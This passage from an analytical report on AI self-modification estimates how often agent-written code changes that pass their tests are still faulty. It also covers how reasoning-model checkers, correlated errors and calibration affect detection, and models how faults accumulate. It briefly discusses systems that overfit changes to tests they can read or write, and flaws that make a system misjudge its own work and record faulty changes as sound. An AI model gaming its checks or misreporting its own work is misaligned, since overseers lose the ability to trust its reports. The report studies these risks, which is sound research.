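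Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. According to estimates by He and colleagues, each developer at that month's level of AI use made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The flat revert rate could therefore mean that AI review works as well as human review, or that fewer people were there to notice faults.

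A simple formula separates these possibilities. Let r be the residual error rate, d the probability that developers notice a fault and respond by undoing the change, and u the share of changes they undo for other reasons, such as a cancelled feature. Then:

revert rate = r × d + u

If u is zero, a revert rate of 2% could result from a residual error rate of 4% with half of the faulty changes undone, or from one of 8% with a quarter undone. The revert rate alone is therefore not enough to determine the residual error rate.

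Developers may also repair a fault with a further change instead of undoing the original, which lowers d. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. They found that developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix, compared with a new feature, in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change, but the data did not show whether a fix touched the same files.

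When output grows quickly, the share of reverts looks low because many recent changes haven't been in use long enough for anyone to find their faults. The company's figures also attribute each revert to the developer who made it, who may be undoing someone else's work, so they can't show whether developers undo AI-written changes more often than human ones.

A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden increase in obvious breakages, the kind that people notice within days and can trace to one change. He and colleagues conclude no more than this. They say that their measures miss harm to the code's maintainability and faults that don't lead to a revert or a quick fix.

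### The measured rates

The table gives residual error rates for changes that had already passed their tests. It leaves out the Bun port and the revert study because neither provides such a rate.

| Study | Changes examined | Meaning of "wrong" | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues | 84 patches from repair tools | Not found correct by a reader | 87% |
| *SWE-Bench+* | Patches by a GPT-4 agent | Incorrect or incomplete | 22.3% |
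| Yu and colleagues | 546 patches by the top two agents | Fails new tests or the corrected log reader | 1.1% and 2.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 584 patches on 26 weakly tested tasks | Fails new tests | 15.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 patches by three agents | Fails the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 patches | Definitely wrong (estimate from a sample) | 11.0% |
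| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 patches | Behaves differently from the reference fix | 29.6% |
| Kachroo and colleagues | 331 patches by one agent | Behaves differently from the reference fix | 28.4% |
| METR | 265 patches by five models | Maintainers would reject it | About half, after correction |

Of these estimates, 11% is the most useful for ordinary bug fixes by the agents of 2024 and 2025, because it comes closest to counting actual faults across a whole set of accepted changes. Applying it directly to self-modification would be a mistake.

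Newer models may make fewer mistakes, which would lower the residual error rate even with the same tests. But they also take on larger changes, and a change of several hundred lines has more room for faults than one of 17 lines.

SWE-bench tasks also come with a description written by someone else and a reference fix known to work. A system that proposes its own improvement has no reference fix to compare with and may have only a loose idea of what the new code should do in unusual cases. Even with the reference fixes, Wang and colleagues could not classify two thirds of their sample because the requirements were unclear.

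The agents in these studies could not see the tests. If a self-modifying system can read its tests, write them or retry until it passes, more of its accepted changes may be overfitted to the tests, as they were in program repair. This could happen even if the system never tries to deceive the checker.

Finally, a faulty self-modification, unlike a bad patch to a plotting library, may leave the system worse at writing or testing its next change. The error rate measured for one change may therefore not hold for the next.

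## How much can informal reasoning add to testing?

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests are wrong. Reasoning about the code could catch some of these, because it can cover inputs that the tests don't include. Measurements from 2026 suggest that also having a reasoning model check the patches might lower the 11% to between 2% and 8%.

### The certificate template

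Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, introduced semi-formal reasoning as a way to make a language model more careful. They gave a model two patches for the same bug and asked whether both would pass and fail the same tests. The model could search and read the project's files but could not run the project's code. In the standard version of the task, it reasoned freely and answered yes or no. In the semi-formal version, it had to fill in a template, which they call a certificate:

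1. A definition: two patches are equivalent if every test has the same result with both.
2. Premises that state what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each test, a claim that it will pass or fail with each patch, and a trace of the execution that leads to that result.
4. A test that would have different results, if the answer is no, or a reason why no such test exists, if the answer is yes.
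5. A conclusion that follows from the definition.

No program checks these steps, so the argument can still be wrong. Ugare and Chandra think the template helps because the model has to gather evidence before it reaches a conclusion.

The paper's main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django printed two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000. One patch tried to fix this with `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and another with `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Python's built-in `format` function would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are 76. The second patch also gives 76, so the model, when reasoning freely, concluded that the patches were equivalent.

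But the file that contains this code defines its own `format` function, which Python uses instead of the built-in one. The local function expects a date and crashes when it receives the number 476. The template required the model to trace the call, so it looked up the definition and found the difference.

### What the template improved

Ugare and Chandra first tested the method on 170 hard pairs of patches from SWE-bench Verified. For pairs in which only one patch passed the tests, they chose patches that looked alike. The template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8% but required 2.8 times as many steps.

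The published percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. The template cut wrong answers from 22 to 7 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on the non-equivalent pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the measured gain therefore came from rejecting fewer sound changes. Wrong answers on non-equivalent pairs are the more serious error, because the checker then treats a failing patch as a passing one.

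The second test used 200 patches, half of them correct, that an agent had written for randomly selected tasks. The model compared each patch with the reference fix. Opus 4.5 judged 93.0% of the patches correctly with the template and 87.0% without it. A simple measure of text similarity between the patch and the reference fix, with the best possible threshold, reached 73%.

The remaining errors on these 200 patches were mainly of three kinds:

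- The model assumed what a function does without tracing it fully, although the template told it to.
- It guessed from a function's name what an outside library does, because the library's source code was not available.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would be affected.

The template doesn't help every model. When models had to find the faulty lines in Java programs, it raised the share of bugs that Opus 4.5 located from 43.3% to 47.8%, but Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with it.

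### Predicting tests and establishing correctness

In all these patch comparisons, an answer counts as right if it agrees with the tests. A model with perfect accuracy would therefore accept every patch that passes, including the 11% that are wrong. The template even includes an instruction to consider only the unusual cases that existing tests cover.

This makes sense for Ugare and Chandra's purpose, which is to replace running tests. Developers who train a coding model may need to judge huge numbers of patches, and setting up each project so that its tests can run takes a lot of work. But a self-modifying system that can run its own tests gets no new information from predicting their results.

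To add to testing, the model has to determine whether any permitted input would make the changed code violate its specification. This is a harder question because it covers far more inputs than the tests do, and there is usually no reference fix to compare against. The accuracy figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well semi-formal reasoning would find the faults that tests miss.

### From accuracy to a residual error rate

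Accuracy alone doesn't determine how many accepted changes are faulty. Let b be the share of proposed changes that are faulty (the base rate), m the probability that the checker accepts a faulty change, and s the probability that it accepts a sound one. Then:

residual error rate = b × m / [b × m + (1 − b) × s]

On the hard pairs, the checker accepted 17.1% of faulty proposals (m) and 93% of sound ones (s). If we assume that 20% of proposals are faulty, then out of 1,000 proposals the checker accepts about 34 of the 200 faulty ones and 744 of the 800 sound ones. About 34 of the 778 accepted proposals are therefore faulty, a residual error rate of 4.4%. With free reasoning, the same calculation gives 6.4%.

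The figure of 17.1% comes from only 70 pairs. Given sampling error alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%, which would put the residual error rate between 2.6% and 6.9%. The 200 sampled patches give a lower estimate of that rate, which would be 3.4% even if all 14 of the model's errors there were false acceptances.

Odds make it easier to see how much the check contributes:

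odds that an accepted change is faulty = odds before the check × m/s

Here m/s is 0.184, so acceptance divides the odds by about 5.4, whatever the base rate. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and acceptance changes them to about 1 to 22.

### Newer tasks and a stronger model

Later results are less favourable. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried the same kind of template with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two sets of recent tasks. The model saw the patch and the tests but no reference fix, and had to predict whether the patch would pass. Half of the patches in each set were bad. The model's accuracy was 68.8% on 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live and 69.0% on 200 patches from DeepSWE.

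The published scores imply that the model accepted 36 of the 64 bad patches in the first set and 57 of the 100 in the second, and that it wrongly rejected only 4 of the 64 good patches and 5 of the 100. At either set's rates, if 20% of proposed patches were faulty, about 13% of the accepted ones would be too, because acceptance divides the odds of a fault by only about 1.7.

| Share of proposals that are faulty | Residual error rate, hard pairs (Opus 4.5) | Residual error rate, DeepSWE (Opus 4.8) |
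|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 42.4% | 70.6% |

Several differences could explain the gap. Opus 4.5 always had a second patch for comparison, and it may have seen some of the SWE-bench projects' fixes during training. The DeepSWE tasks are also much larger, with a median solution of 844 lines. The researchers paired good and bad patches that the same agent had written for the same task, so the bad ones looked plausible. They also ran the template only once on each patch, as a baseline for their own method.

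In that method, a separate program keeps a record of the model's claims. It checks that each line of code the model cites exists, but it can't check whether the line supports the claim. It also rejects any verdict that contradicts the record, such as accepting a patch after the model has predicted that a test will fail. This helped weaker models considerably. On SWE-bench-Live, the share of bad patches that the open model GLM-5 rejected nearly tripled. With Opus 4.8, accuracy rose only to about 71% on both sets, and He, Wang and colleagues don't claim an effect for that model.

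In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) also found that patches are hard to judge without running them. They measured how often a checker scores a correct patch higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would achieve 50%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.9% on patches from SWE-bench Verified and 59.5% on a set of patches in several programming languages. A much smaller model that they trained for this purpose reached 81.0% and 72.1%.

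A coding model trained on the small model's verdicts instead of test results solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the 62.4% it solved after training with real tests. Training can tolerate many wrong verdicts because it averages over thousands of them, but a system deciding whether to adopt one particular change can't average out errors this way.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much reasoning could add to testing. If 11% of changes that pass their tests are wrong, and reasoning works as well as it did on the hard pairs, 2.2% of the changes it accepts will be wrong. With the DeepSWE figures, 6.9% will be. In Anthropic's retrospective analysis, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which implies an error rate of at least 7.6%. The last figure may be the most realistic, because those bugs had all escaped the company's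 other checks.

### Claims that a test can settle

A system can rely less on the model's judgement by asking the model for an input that makes the code fail, then running the code on that input. Kachroo and colleagues used this approach on SWE-bench patches and on 1,200 pairs of short Python programs from EquiBench, a benchmark that labels each pair as equivalent or not. Their system's answers differed from 230 of the labels. Running the programs on the inputs it proposed showed that 216 of those labels were wrong.

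In one pair labelled equivalent, both programs add up the first n digits after the decimal point of a fraction. One does exact long division, and the other converts the fraction to a decimal number of limited precision. For 10/3 and 16 digits, the right answer is 16 × 3 = 48, but the second program gives 50 because rounding turns the last digit into a 5. A random test could easily miss this, but a reader who knows how computers store decimals would know to check for rounding errors.

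He, Wang and colleagues tested how often this approach raises false alarms, using 142 pairs of small Java programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. The open model GLM-5 had to write a program that triggered the suspected fault, and a separate program ran it to check whether the fault occurred. The model succeeded on all 142 faulty versions. It submitted attempts against 138 of the repaired versions, and none worked.

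A crash found by this method proves that the fault exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that the code is sound. On real Java projects, GLM-5 confirmed 293 of 475 warnings about one type of error and left the rest undecided. A self-modifying system could use such searches to reject more faulty changes without rejecting sound ones, but it would still have to judge how strongly a failed search suggests that a change is sound.

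### Cleanroom software engineering

Engineers combined informal arguments with testing long before language models existed. Harlan Mills, Michael Dyer and Richard Linger described one such process, developed at IBM, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (1987). Programmers built a system in stages and, instead of running the code to debug it, argued to their colleagues step by step that each part met its specification. A separate team then tested the system on inputs drawn at random from its expected use and estimated its reliability from the times between failures.

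Mills and his colleagues reported that human verification and statistical testing worked well together. Statistical testing found the mistakes that remained after human verification more easily than those that remained after debugging. This is probably because a mistake in an argument often affects common inputs, which random tests reach quickly. Debugging removes the failures that programmers happen to see and can leave or create obscure ones.

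Cleanroom projects reported their quality as defects per thousand lines of code, so the residual error rate for a change depends on its length. Suppose, for illustration, that a process leaves one fault per thousand lines, scattered at random. A change of 17 lines, the average for the reference fixes in METR's sample, would then have a 1.7% chance of containing a fault. A change of 844 lines, the median for DeepSWE, would have a 57% chance.

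An AI could copy the Cleanroom process by giving the roles of programmer, reviewer and tester to separate copies of a model. In the original process, people filled these roles and could notice each other's misunderstandings, but copies of one model may all have the same ones.

### When a second check multiplies confidence

If one check misses a faulty change with probability m₁ and another with probability m₂, it is tempting to multiply the two. The correct formula is:

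P(both miss a fault) = m₁ × P(second misses it, given that the first did)

This equals m₁ × m₂ only if the second check is as good at finding the faults that escaped the first as it is at finding faults in general. The following rates again assume that 20% of proposals are faulty, and that both checks have the accuracy measured on the hard pairs. If their errors are independent, adding the second check lowers the residual error rate from 4.4% to 0.8%. If the second check misses half of the faults that the first missed, the rate is 2.4%. If both make exactly the same errors, it stays at 4.4%.

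Two checkers can miss the same faults even if they have nothing in common, simply because some faults are harder to find. Let θ be the probability that a check misses a particular fault. If two equally good checks work separately on each fault, then:

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose that four faults in five are obvious and every check finds them, while each check independently misses each of the remaining faults with probability 85.5%. The average miss rate is then 17.1%, as on the hard pairs. Two checks together miss 14.6% of all faults, not the 2.9% that multiplying their average miss rates would suggest, because the second check finds only about one in seven of the faults that the first missed.

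The shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment fit this pattern, because some inputs were harder than others for all the programmers to handle correctly.

A second check also adds little if it rejects almost nothing. When GLM-5 reasoned freely about the 100 bad DeepSWE patches, it failed to reject 94 of them. Another open model, MiniMax M2.5, failed to reject 99. At least 93 bad patches therefore got past both, whether or not the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

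Combining tests with an argument is better than combining two arguments, because tests and arguments have different weaknesses. If a model wrongly guesses what a library function does, it may base its whole argument on that guess, but running the code once can expose the mistake. An argument can cover an input that nobody thought to test. This advantage disappears if the tests and the argument are based on the same misunderstanding of the requirement.

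Littlewood and Rushby's calculation bounds the chance that a complex program and its simple backup both fail, without assuming that they fail independently. A reasoning model can't be the backup, because the backup must have some chance of being faultless, and the model's errors on the hard pairs show that it is imperfect. But the model could help review a small monitor that serves as the backup. If 4.4% of monitors that pass such a review are faulty, and the main program fails once in 10,000 demands, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 4.4 in a million. This assumes that whether the monitor is faulty doesn't depend on whether the main program fails, which is doubtful if one model wrote both.

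### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across developers. The study did not test models as code reviewers, but it gives reason to doubt that a second model's approval is independent evidence.

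The risk is greater when the same model writes and checks the code. Models sometimes copied a contest program's mistake into its specification, and a model reviewing its own change may similarly accept the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

Kachroo and colleagues gave the two programs in each comparison to separate copies of the model, because a model given both may adjust its account of each to fit an assumption that they agree. But both copies could still make the same mistake about what a Python function does.

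Asking one model several times has a similar limit. Zeng and colleagues averaged repeated verdicts on the same patch to make their training signal more stable. Averaging removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model misreads the code the same way every time, the average is just as wrong as a single verdict, and the agreement makes it look more certain.

A self-modifying system could measure this dependence by inserting known faults into sound changes, running both checks on them, and counting how many faults the second check finds among those the first missed. The result would hold only for faults of the kind it inserted.

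### How well do models know when they are right?

A checker's errors would do less harm if it could flag its doubtful verdicts, because the system could then accept only the changes the checker rated with the most confidence. For this reason, Kachroo and colleagues let their system answer "unclear" when its evidence conflicts or leaves part of a program unexamined. How well such a rule works depends on calibration, which is how closely the checker's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

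In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) found that the models they tested were generally not well calibrated about whether their own code was correct. Adjusting the models' confidence scores against known results improved their calibration. A self-modifying system could make the same adjustment using a record of its earlier changes, but changing the model that does the checking could make that record out of date.

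Detailed reasoning can also increase confidence without increasing accuracy. Ugare and Chandra describe a question about whether a Python program needed a particular check for a missing folder name. Using the template, Opus 4.5 traced five functions, found a way for the name to be empty and wrongly concluded that the check was necessary. It gave more evidence than most correct answers did, but it had missed code elsewhere that already handled this case.

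Good calibration at ordinary levels of confidence is also weak evidence of good calibration at extreme ones. To test a claim of 95% confidence, a researcher can collect 1,000 verdicts made at that level and see whether about 50 are wrong. A claim of 99.9999% confidence allows only one error in a million. By the 3/n limit, a researcher would need about three million verdicts without an error to support such a claim with 95% confidence.

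Smaller tests can't distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 99.9999% confidence to its verdicts but is right only 99.9% of the time. Its error rate is a thousand times what its stated confidence implies, but it would still have an 82% chance of making no errors in a test of 200 verdicts.

Common measures of calibration can also hide the problem, because they typically average the gap between confidence and accuracy over all verdicts. If a model makes the 99.9999% claim in 1% of its verdicts and is right in only 99% of those, they add only 0.0001 to the average gap. But a system that adopted only the changes that received this claim would adopt 10,000 times as many faulty ones as it expected.

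### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Another line of research tries to estimate very small probabilities of failure without waiting for the failures to happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies how to estimate how often a model will produce a certain output when its inputs come from a precisely defined distribution.

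They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as sequences of Python code fragments that end in a colon. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, which is usually too few to see the event even once.

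One group of methods, called importance sampling, makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of an input x, and q(x) is its probability under a new distribution, then:

P(event) = average, over inputs drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, and 0 if it does not]

Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a word that appears in one input in a million. A tester could draw inputs so that half of them contain the word, then weight each failure by the word's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Half of the inputs fail, so the average is one in a million, the true failure rate. Wu and Hilton used the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to find inputs worth sampling more often.

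The other group of methods, activation extrapolation, can estimate the event's probability without finding an input that causes it. The most successful version runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

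Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that computes the cryptographic function SHA-256. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random.

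*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest events, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probabilities. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before comparing them, which nobody could do in a real application because the true probabilities would be unknown.

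The researchers' own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the rare token, makes varied copies and repeats the process until some copies produce the token. Multiplying the shares that survive each step gives the estimate, which is accurate only if their statistical description of typical activations is accurate.

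The best method depends on which error is worse. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A system deciding whether to trust its own changes has good reason to prefer overestimates, since an underestimate could lead it to adopt a dangerous change.

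*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, goes further and uses no samples. It calculates the average output of a simple kind of neural network from the network's structure, much more efficiently than sampling does. The result applies to wide, untrained networks with random weights. The structure that a network gains from training, which makes it useful, may break the regularities the calculation relies on.

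None of these methods can yet estimate how often an AI would write a faulty change to its own code. Wu and Hilton's inputs consist of tokens chosen independently of one another, and their rare outputs are single tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest extending the approach to faulty code by defining the rare event as a model writing a program in which GPT-4, when asked, reports a bug. But this would estimate the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, leaving out every fault that GPT-4 overlooks.

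## How does error accumulate over many self-modifications?

The 4.4% residual error rate calculated above for a reasoning model on hard pairs of patches might be tolerable for a single change, but a self-modifying system takes the same risk again with every change it adopts. If the risk never falls, the chance of at least one fault rises towards certainty. This is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's case for proof. Several people who replied to him in 2012 and 2013 accepted the arithmetic but doubted that real errors accumulate this way.

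### The basic formula

Let e be the probability that an accepted change is faulty, given that all the earlier ones were sound. As in the earlier examples, after N accepted changes:

total error = 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

When N × e is small, the total error is close to N × e. The total error is about 63% when N × e reaches 1.

| Probability that a change is faulty (e) | 100 changes | 1,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
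|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 98.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | Negligible | Negligible | 0.001% | 1% |

At 4.4%, a fault is more likely than not by the 16th change.

These figures count every fault, though perhaps only a few would be catastrophic. Nobody has measured that share, but suppose for illustration that it is one in 10,000. With an error rate of 4.4% per change, the chance of a catastrophe is then only 0.04% over 100 changes, but about 99% over a million.

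### If the risk falls with each change

The formula assumes that e stays the same. In the 2013 discussion, one commenter pointed out that if the probabilities of catastrophe at successive stages were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total would stay below 2% (it comes to about 1.1%). He expected something like this by default, and compared it to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time before its growth became dependable. Another participant asked what would make the risk fall. He thought it implausible that people or weaker AIs would help that much by solving a series of problems for the system between modifications.

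The risk of error in each change has to fall quickly for the total risk to stay small. If it is 1% for the first change and 1%/n for the nth, the total risk reaches 19% after a billion changes and keeps rising towards 100%. If it is 1%/n² for the nth change, the total never exceeds 1.7%.

A system cannot show from its own record that its risk is falling fast enough to keep the total bounded. A run of n sound changes supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/n. That limit falls in proportion to 1/n, and risks that fall at that rate add up without bound. If the risk of the nth change were 1%/n², the thousandth change would have a risk of one in 100 million. Supporting that figure from experience would take about 300 million similar changes, all sound, and the system would have made only 999. The actual risk might still be that low, but the evidence would have to come from somewhere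 else, such as a better checker or an argument about the code.

### If the changes share a flaw

A commenter in the 2012 discussion argued that faulty self-modifications cannot be independent. Either the system has a flaw that corrupts its modifications with some frequency, or it has no such flaw. Let s be the probability that the flaw exists, and f the probability that it corrupts any one change. If nothing else can go wrong, then:

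total error = s × [1 − (1 − f)ᴺ]

If faults arise only when the verifier has a particular flaw, the chance of at least one faulty change can never exceed the chance that the verifier has that flaw. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that a flawed verifier gives each change a separate 1% chance of being faulty. The average change then has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, but the chance of at least one fault in 1,000 changes is about 10%. If the changes were independent and had the same average risk, it would be about 63%.

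The commenter added that a record of sound changes makes a flaw less likely, at least if the flaw would corrupt changes often. Suppose again that s is 10%, and that the first ten changes are all sound. The table shows the chance that the flaw exists anyway, and the chance that it will corrupt at least one of the next 1,000 changes.

| How often the flaw corrupts a change | Chance that it exists after ten sound changes | Chance of a fault in the next 1,000 |
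|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9% | 6.3% |

Ten sound changes almost rule out the first flaw but are very weak evidence about the other two, just as clean tests are weak evidence about rare failures. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice a corrupted change. If the flaw makes the system misjudge its own work, corrupted changes may be recorded as sound.

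Yudkowsky hoped that proof would leave only shared risk of this kind, but SWE-bench evidence suggests that tested changes also carry separate risks. The wrong patches that Wang and colleagues examined had many causes. Some may reflect shared weaknesses in the models, but each new task also contained something new that the agents could misunderstand.

### If the system repairs its faults

Another commenter in 2012 objected that a bug need not survive a billion modifications, because the fourth or tenth generation of the system might find it. He argued that a small risk at each step does not have to add up to near-certain failure, though he did not claim that success was certain.

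A simple model shows how much repair could help. It is an illustration worked out here, not a published result. Each accepted change adds a fault with probability e. Between one change and the next, the system finds and removes each existing fault with probability d. If F is the average number of faults present, then:

F after the next change = (1 − d) × F + e

The average number of faults settles at F = e/d, where faults are removed as fast as they are added. If e is 4.4% and d is 5%, so that a fault lasts for 20 changes on average, the average settles at 0.88 faults, and the system has about a 41% chance of containing none at any moment. Without repair, it would accumulate 44 faults over 1,000 changes. The total error is almost 100% with or without repair, so the number of faults present is a more useful measure for ordinary bugs.

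The reply to this commenter was that a bug in the part of the system that decides on modifications might never be corrected. Such a bug could, for example, make the system mislabel bugs and add more of them. Suppose that the system can never find 2% of new faults, and that it repairs the rest as before. After 1,000 changes, it would contain 0.88 permanent faults on average, as many as the repairable ones, and the chance of at least one permanent fault would be 59%. After 10,000 changes, the average would be 8.8. The original formula therefore still applies, with e reduced to the rate of permanent faults.

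Removing a fault also doesn't undo the damage it has already done. For example, a fault that acts only once can delete the archive of earlier versions, and removing the fault afterward won't restore the archive.

### If a fault weakens the checker

So far, a fault has had no effect on the next change. In a self-modifying system it might make the agent worse at writing code, or make the checker worse at rejecting bad code. The same illustrative model can include this effect. Let g be the amount by which each fault present raises the error rate. The next change is then faulty with probability e + g × F, up to a maximum of 100%, and:

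F after the next change = (1 − d) × F + e + g × F

If g is smaller than d, the average number of faults settles at e/(d − g). If g is larger than d, the number of faults grows exponentially until every change is faulty. A fault lasts for 1/d changes on average and adds g to the error rate each time, so it causes about g/d further faults before the system removes it. When g/d is above 1, each generation of faults is larger than the last, as with infections in a growing epidemic.

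The table again takes e as 4.4% and d as 5%.

| Rise in the error rate for each fault present (g) | Average faults after 100 changes | Average faults after 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 percentage points | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 percentage points | 7.5 | 20 |

In the last row, the error rate reaches 100% after about 150 changes. The system then adds a fault with every change and removes one in 20 of the faults present, so the number of faults levels off at 20. All four systems would contain about one fault or fewer during the first 20 or 30 changes, so there would be little warning early on.

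In this model, if a fault disables the search for faults, d drops to zero, and error then grows exponentially for any positive g. Nobody has measured g or d for a real self-modifying system. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some indirect evidence that g is not zero, because when its designers removed the archive, one poor modification made later improvements harder.

### A theorem about imperfect agents

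*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves a result about error accumulation that does not depend on invented rates. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, provided it judges the future by its present goals. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that are almost perfectly rational.

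At each step, their agent chooses an action and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) it will follow at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future, so a unit of utility one step later counts for only γ units now. Its expected total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ). They call the agent an ε-optimizer if the expected value of its choice is at most ε below that of the best available choice.

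The result also assumes that the agent can adopt any policy at any time, that nobody outside can correct it, and that its utility depends on what happens in the world and not on the modifications themselves. It describes how badly such an agent could do in the worst case, not how badly it probably would do.

Suppose that the agent is an ε-optimizer when it starts. The theorem compares the policy it is following at step t with its original policy, and limits the expected loss of future value:

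expected loss at step t ≤ the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

The first limit follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the first step. The agent's first choice can be at most ε worse than the best one, so γᵗ⁻¹ × δ ≤ ε, and dividing by γᵗ⁻¹ gives the limit. The second limit holds because the agent cannot lose more than all the value available. Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent whose loss is within a factor of γ of the limit, so no proof could lower the limit by much.

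For example, suppose γ is 0.99, so the agent can expect at most 100 units, and ε is 0.01. The permitted loss doubles about every 69 steps and reaches all 100 units after about 920 steps. Making the agent a hundred times more accurate, by reducing ε to 0.0001, delays this only until about step 1,380.

A single modification can cause the deterioration. At the first step, this agent could install a successor that works perfectly for 1,000 steps and then never does anything useful again. Discounted to the present, the loss would be about 0.004 units, which is within the permitted error. An agent that cared only about discounted utility would have no reason to avoid this. Tětek and colleagues think the result matters because designers often add discounting only to make the calculations manageable, while still caring about the distant future.

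Imperfect knowledge has a milder effect than imperfect choice. If an agent always makes the best choice according to its beliefs and goals, but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, however long it runs. Similar limits apply if its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong or it discounts too heavily. Such an agent never adopts a policy it judges to be worse, and its judgments are nearly right, so self-modification adds nothing to the loss. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes a mistake in the axioms, which all changes share, from a new risk in every change. However, real systems choose their changes imperfectly, so these limits do not apply to them.

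Both results leave out the repair and outside correction that the 2012 commenter relied on. Tětek and colleagues list the absence of correction by human operators among the assumptions most worth changing, and suggest replacing the worst-case analysis with a full probabilistic one.

### Coding agents that build on their own work

Experiments in 2026 began to measure what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of related changes averaging 570 lines. (*SWE-Milestone* is also called EvoClaw, the name used in *Agentic Software* (2026).) An agent receives the milestones in an order that respects their dependencies, and its code carries over from one to the next. For comparison, the same agents attempted each milestone separately, starting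 from the project's correct code.

The score for a milestone combines the share of required new tests that pass with a measure of how few old tests the agent broke. Agents scored above 80% on isolated milestones, but when they had to build on their own code, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No agent completed more than 13.4% of the milestones without failing a test, and most of the milestones completed this way were early ones.

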